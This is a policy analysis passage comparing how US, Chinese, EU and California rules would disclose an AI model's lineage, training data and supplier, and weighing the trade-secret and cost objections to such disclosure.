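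A statute or federal purchasing contract that required a country label would need to define origin. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* notes that Singapore's Sea-Lion uses Alibaba's Qwen as its base. Sea-Lion's label would be Singapore if origin meant the publisher's country, but China if it meant the base model's. Neither label would describe the training data, and one based on lineage would also miss a Chinese teacher model whose outputs trained an American student. An agency doing a security review would learn more from the names of the parent and the data-generating models than from a country, because it could look up known flaws in those models.

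Homeland Security Newswire reports that China's standards body has begun drafting rules for the release and reuse of open models. Legal scholars have separately proposed regulating open models in tiers. One proposal, by Chen Bing of Nankai University, would require a regulatory filing for ordinary open models and a security assessment for frontier models, while developers would in principle keep the most sensitive models closed. In August 2026, Cheung and Wang found growing support for tiered control but no legislation. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) also concludes that the government has not decided how to balance openness against control.

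China's draft export controls are further along. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed 40 additions to its catalogue of controlled technologies, which would prohibit exports of 14 and require licences for 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that 23 of the additions concern AI and that comments were open until 15 November. The criteria for covered models include training compute of 10²⁶ operations, two trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The ministry said the controls would not cover access through APIs and websites.

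The proposed additions are not yet final, but a temporary duty to register exports took effect immediately. It applies when a Chinese company sells or licenses a listed technology abroad, or passes control of it to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear what counts as exporting an AI model. Publishing weights under an open licence might qualify, which would affect what future fine-tuners can download. Companies would register transfers with Chinese officials, and a foreign hospital would not learn from this that its assistant descends from a Chinese model.

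The table compares what the rules and proposals would reveal about descent, training history and supplier.

| Rule and status | Descent | Training history | Supplier | Recipient | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation, in force | Not mentioned in Article 53 itself | Training and testing process | The provider | Authorities, on request | The provider's own stages, or a large modification |
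| EU information for downstream developers, in force | Not mentioned in Article 53 itself | Little beyond capabilities and limits in Article 53 itself | The provider | Firms building AI systems | The provider's own stages, or a large modification |
| EU training summary, in force | Not mentioned in Article 53 itself | Summary of the content | The provider | The public | The provider's own stages, or a large modification |
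| California's AB 2013, in force | No | Summary of the datasets | The developer | The public | Original systems and substantial modifications |
| US country-of-origin labels, under debate | Only if "origin" means lineage | No | Only if "origin" means the publisher | Undecided | Undecided |
| China's rules on reusing open models, in drafting | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
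| China's export registration, in force while the controls are in draft | No | No | The exporter | Chinese authorities | Transfers abroad |

### Trade secrets, costs and the case for disclosure

Jacqui Irwin, the main sponsor of AB 2013, argued that documentation would help consumers "compare competing systems and services" and work around a system's shortcomings (quoted by the law firm Perkins Coie). The argument is stronger for organisations than for individuals. Few people will read a dataset summary before using a chatbot, but a hospital could use one to decide what to test. If a researcher reported a poisoned dataset or a backdoor in a widely used base model, the hospital could also check its suppliers' records. For that check, the base model's name would be at least as useful as the twelve items on California's list.

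xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court, arguing that it forces developers to reveal trade secrets and that terms such as "high-level" and "datasets" are unconstitutionally vague. According to the Wikipedia article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, commentators at the Institute for Law & AI reply that voluntary compliance by OpenAI and Anthropic weakens the trade-secret argument. Their compliance suggests that a company can write a disclosure it is willing to publish, but that disclosure may not be informative, and xAI's data mixture may still have commercial value.

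xAI's two objections are also in some tension. The vague wording allows a summary too general to reveal anything valuable. If California defined exactly how much detail a summary needed, it could resolve the vagueness complaint but strengthen the trade-secret complaint.

The EU handles secrecy partly by giving different information to different readers. Authorities can see the full technical documentation but must keep it confidential, while the public gets a summary. This is a reasonable compromise for a data recipe, although the hospital depends on regulators to notice problems it cannot see. Downstream developers have a weaker right to information than regulators, because Article 53 makes it subject to trade secret protection.

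Suppliers have a weaker case for keeping the base model's name secret than for keeping a data recipe secret, especially when the weights of both the base and fine-tuned models are public and anyone can compare them. A company that offers only a hosted product has more to protect, but it could still name the base model to a regulator in confidence.

Cost is a better objection to detailed data records. Firm 3 could describe 10,000 generated discharge letters in an afternoon, but finding the owners and copyright status of millions of scraped web pages could cost more than a short fine-tuning run. The EU avoids this problem by exempting most fine-tuners entirely. A less drastic rule would require a short record from every commercial fine-tuner, with the hash of its starting weights, the compute it used and a summary of its own data. Training software can supply the hash and the compute automatically.

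Such a duty would still miss some suppliers. The EU's definition of a provider covers only those who supply a model in the course of a commercial activity, so if firm 2 were a hobbyist who uploaded an improved Dutch version, it might fall outside the law. The law would still cover firm 3, so the hash in firm 3's record would still reveal the gap.
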